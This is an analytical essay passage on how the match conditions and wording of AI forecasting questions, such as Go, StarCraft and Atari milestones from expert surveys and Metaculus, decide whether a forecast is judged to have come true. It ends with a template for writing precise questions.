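### How wording decides a question

Match conditions also matter when someone has to judge whether a forecast came true. In December 2015, the user Adrian (2015) asked on Metaculus, a forecasting website, whether an AI would beat a ranked professional at Go. Metaculus resolved the question as yes in March 2016, the month AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

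Two months after that match, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) began the survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They asked AI researchers when an AI would beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played. They noted that AlphaGo had probably played 100 million games against itself, while Lee had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. The median forecast was about 2034.

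The 352 researchers who took part each gave dates for some of 32 milestones. A milestone counted as "feasible" if one of the best-funded laboratories could reach it in less than a year if it chose to. The median for each of the four milestones below is the year by which the combined forecasts gave it a 50 per cent chance of being feasible.

| Milestone | Main conditions | Median forecast in 2016 | Later verdicts |
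|---|---|---|---|
| Go | No more training games than the best players have played | About 2034 | Unmet in 2023 |
| StarCraft II | Win at least half of games against the best players, given a video of the screen | 2022 | Unmet in 2019; in 2023 first met, then unmet |
| All Atari games | Outperform professional game testers with no game-specific knowledge | 2025 | Probably met in 2020; met in 2022; unmet in 2023 |
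| Half of Atari games | Outperform novices after 20 minutes of play | About 2023 | Unmet in 2023 |

The 2023 verdicts come from *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI*, a post by a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities. The researcher first counted the StarCraft milestone as met. A reader objected that AlphaStar had beaten 99.8 per cent of players but not the champions. The researcher had taken "the best human players" to mean professionals, but agreed that it should probably mean the very best. AlphaStar had won two out of three games against Serral, a top player, but Serral had played under heavy restrictions, so the researcher changed the verdict to unmet.

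Another reader thought either verdict was reasonable. AlphaStar never played from video, but a laboratory could probably have trained a program to turn the picture into the data AlphaStar used, and a version with no speed limit might have beaten anyone. On that view, the answer depends on how generously one reads "feasible" and on whether the question implied a human speed limit, which its wording did not mention.

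Assessments of the Atari milestone differ. In *Atari early*, Grace (2020) checked its conditions after DeepMind announced that its program Agent57 had beaten the human baseline on all 57 games in a standard test set. The baseline came mostly from a professional tester who had practised each game for about two hours and played with the sound off. Grace easily found higher scores online for a few games, so the tester was probably not a top player, but the milestone only required beating testers. The test set covers a fraction of the hundreds of Atari games, but its developers picked 50 of the 57 at random from a list of 123. She concluded that the milestone was more likely than not feasible. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counted it as met, while the Rethink Priorities researcher did not.

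Part of the disagreement arises because the Rethink Priorities researcher counted only what laboratories had publicly achieved, which is stricter than the survey's definition. The respondents had expected AI to beat the best players at the video game Angry Birds by about 2019, but it had not done so by 2023. The researcher thought this was mainly because no laboratory had seriously tried.

Verdicts like these affect how accurate the forecasters appear. The post uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Answering 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25. The survey's forecasts scored 0.19 at first and 0.21 after the researcher changed two disputed verdicts out of 32, one on StarCraft and one on explaining moves in games. Those two changes removed a third of the forecasters' lead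 over always answering 50 per cent.

Two Metaculus questions about StarCraft had different outcomes because they set different standards for the opponent. One asked when an AI would impressively defeat a professional, and it resolved on 24 January 2019, the day DeepMind announced AlphaStar's wins, about six months earlier than the median forecast. A user posted the other, *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?*, in November 2019, and it closed four years later without such a win. AlphaStar's win over MaNa did not meet that standard because he was not a top-10 player. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* puts him at about 13th in one 2018 championship ranking, and treats his defeat as the point when AI reached professional level.

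### What later surveys changed

Zhang and colleagues surveyed AI researchers again in 2019 and replaced "feasible" with wording that required someone to have achieved the milestone and made it public. This made it easier to judge whether a milestone had been met, but respondents also had to guess what laboratories would choose to do.

For the main series, Grace's team kept the old wording almost unchanged to compare answers over time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. The team kept all 32 original milestones, whether or not it thought AI had already reached them, and added seven. About 250 people gave dates for each milestone, compared with 24 for StarCraft in 2016. The median dates had moved one year earlier on average since 2022.

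Keeping achieved milestones in a survey has a drawback. A reader of the Rethink Priorities post complained that researchers in the 2022 survey expected some milestones to take years when ChatGPT reached them within months, and that they placed in the future at least one milestone AI had clearly reached before the survey began. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but the results were not yet out when she defended its methods in *FAQ* (2025).

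How a survey phrases its question also changes the dates respondents give. Grace's team asked half the respondents for the year by which an event would have a 50 per cent chance of happening, and the other half for its probability by given years. For machines that outperform people at every task, the first method gave a median of 17 years and the second 34. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists these framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the possibility that optimists are more likely to work in the field.

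One of the seven new milestones raises a question like the StarCraft one. It requires an AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, "without more input from humans". The researchers expected this to take 27 years, until about 2050. Three years later, as Faisal mentions in *ARC Prize 2026*, Levent Alpöge produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the prize problems, with Claude. Whether this meets the milestone depends on how much he contributed, but the forecast now looks far too late either way.

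The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records, and ties many of its questions to a named test. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it asked when an AI would complete software tasks that take an expert eight hours, with 80 per cent success, on METR's benchmark. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. Because the question specifies both task length and success rate, there is much less room for dispute over whether an AI has met it.

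Even these questions need more detail, because benchmarks change. In an earlier round, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark to reach 33 per cent by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. But GPT-5.2 was tested on one quarter's problems, and its score could be lower on a later set. METR's November 2026 estimates also came from a new set of harder tasks, so a question about its benchmark should name the version.

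Readers can also mistake what forecasters were asked. In a discussion of *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, critics pointed out that the institute had reported a 23 per cent probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, when the experts had estimated what share of the panel would later choose the "rapid" description. The institute corrected its report.

### From a game to general ability

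A forecaster may care less about the game than about whether AI is approaching human ability in general. Even a perfectly fair match is weak evidence of that, because a program that can do nothing else may also win. Suppose an AI with general ability would beat the champion 90 per cent of the time and a specialised program with the same training budget would do so 80 per cent of the time. A win is then 1.125 times as likely from the general AI, so it raises a 50 per cent probability that the program has general ability to only 53 per cent.

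Systems trained on one task transferred poorly to others. The copy of AlphaZero trained on chess could not play Go, and OpenAI Five learned new heroes slowly even within the same game. Irpan thought that strategies it had learned with 17 heroes might not carry over to full Dota 2. Training methods transferred much better. The AlphaZero method worked in three games, and volunteers rebuilt it as Leela. After 2017, a forecaster could reasonably expect the method to work in other board games, but the matches gave little evidence about tasks without clear rules and fast practice.

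A surprising win can be a reason to revise one's opinion of the game as well as of the AI. Korzekwa thought AlphaStar's success could mean either that AI could now plan far ahead, balance priorities and invent tactics, or that high-level StarCraft did not require these abilities. AlphaStar tended to trap its own units and persist with failing plans, which gives some support to the second interpretation.

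AI researchers as a group seem to have given game victories little weight. In Grace's 2016 survey, they forecast a 50 per cent chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2061. In the 2022 survey the year was 2060, although the poker, chess, Dota 2 and StarCraft matches had all taken place in between. By late 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it was 2047, 13 years earlier. Nobody asked the respondents why, but the pattern is consistent with their having learned more from systems that could do many things than from game victories.

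The Rethink Priorities researcher also found that, up to early 2023, AI had progressed faster than the 2016 forecasts in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. Someone who had used games as the main guide would have underestimated progress in text and coding.

A game result is better evidence of general ability if the system has not practised the game. One 2016 milestone was to play a randomly chosen computer game about as well as a novice after less than ten minutes, and the median forecast was 2028. ARC-AGI-3 is close to this test, and in 2026 GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on nearly all of its levels. This does not meet the milestone, because the ARC-AGI-3 games are simple and the milestone includes difficult ones. But it is stronger evidence of general learning than a win by a program that spent thousands of years practising one game. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters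 predict 2025 AI progress* cautions that benchmarks may be a weak proxy for general ability.

### A forecasting question with fixed conditions

A question writer can prevent most of these disputes by filling in the blanks in a sentence like this one:

*Before [date], will an AI system score at least [share] of the points in [number] games of [game and version] against [opponent], using only [information] and acting no faster than [limit]?*

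The rest of the question should cover preparation, changes to the system, proof and the possibility that nobody holds a match. That possibility matters most for long-range questions. If the answer is no when no match is held, the forecast depends on developers' interest as well as AI's ability. The writer should therefore add a second question asking whether anyone will hold such a match, so that forecasters can give the chance of a win if it takes place.

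The table fills in the template for StarCraft II. The numbers are examples, and a writer making a different claim would choose others.

| Part of the question | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Score | At least 15 wins in 20 games | An equally strong player would do this only about one time in 50 |
| Game | The version in use at professional tournaments, with maps the tournament organisers choose | Prevents a reduced game or a favourite map |
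| Opponent | A player in the top ten of a named world ranking on the day of the first game, playing their usual race | Settles what "best players" means and excludes a match like TLO's |
| Information | Video and sound only | Excludes a raw interface |
| Speed | At most 29 key presses and clicks in any five seconds | 350 a minute, the top of the usual range Korzekwa found for professionals in battle |
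| Preparation | The player receives 50 games by the same version two weeks before the match | Gives the player a chance to find weaknesses |
| Changes | None to the system between the first game and the last | The result then applies to one version |
| Date | The day of the last game, if the organisers publish all recordings within 90 days | DeepMind announced AlphaStar's win over MaNa five weeks after the games |
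| Disputes | A named person who has no stake in the result decides | Avoids a change of verdict after readers object |
| No match | The answer is no, and a second question asks whether anyone will hold one | Separates ability from developers' interest |
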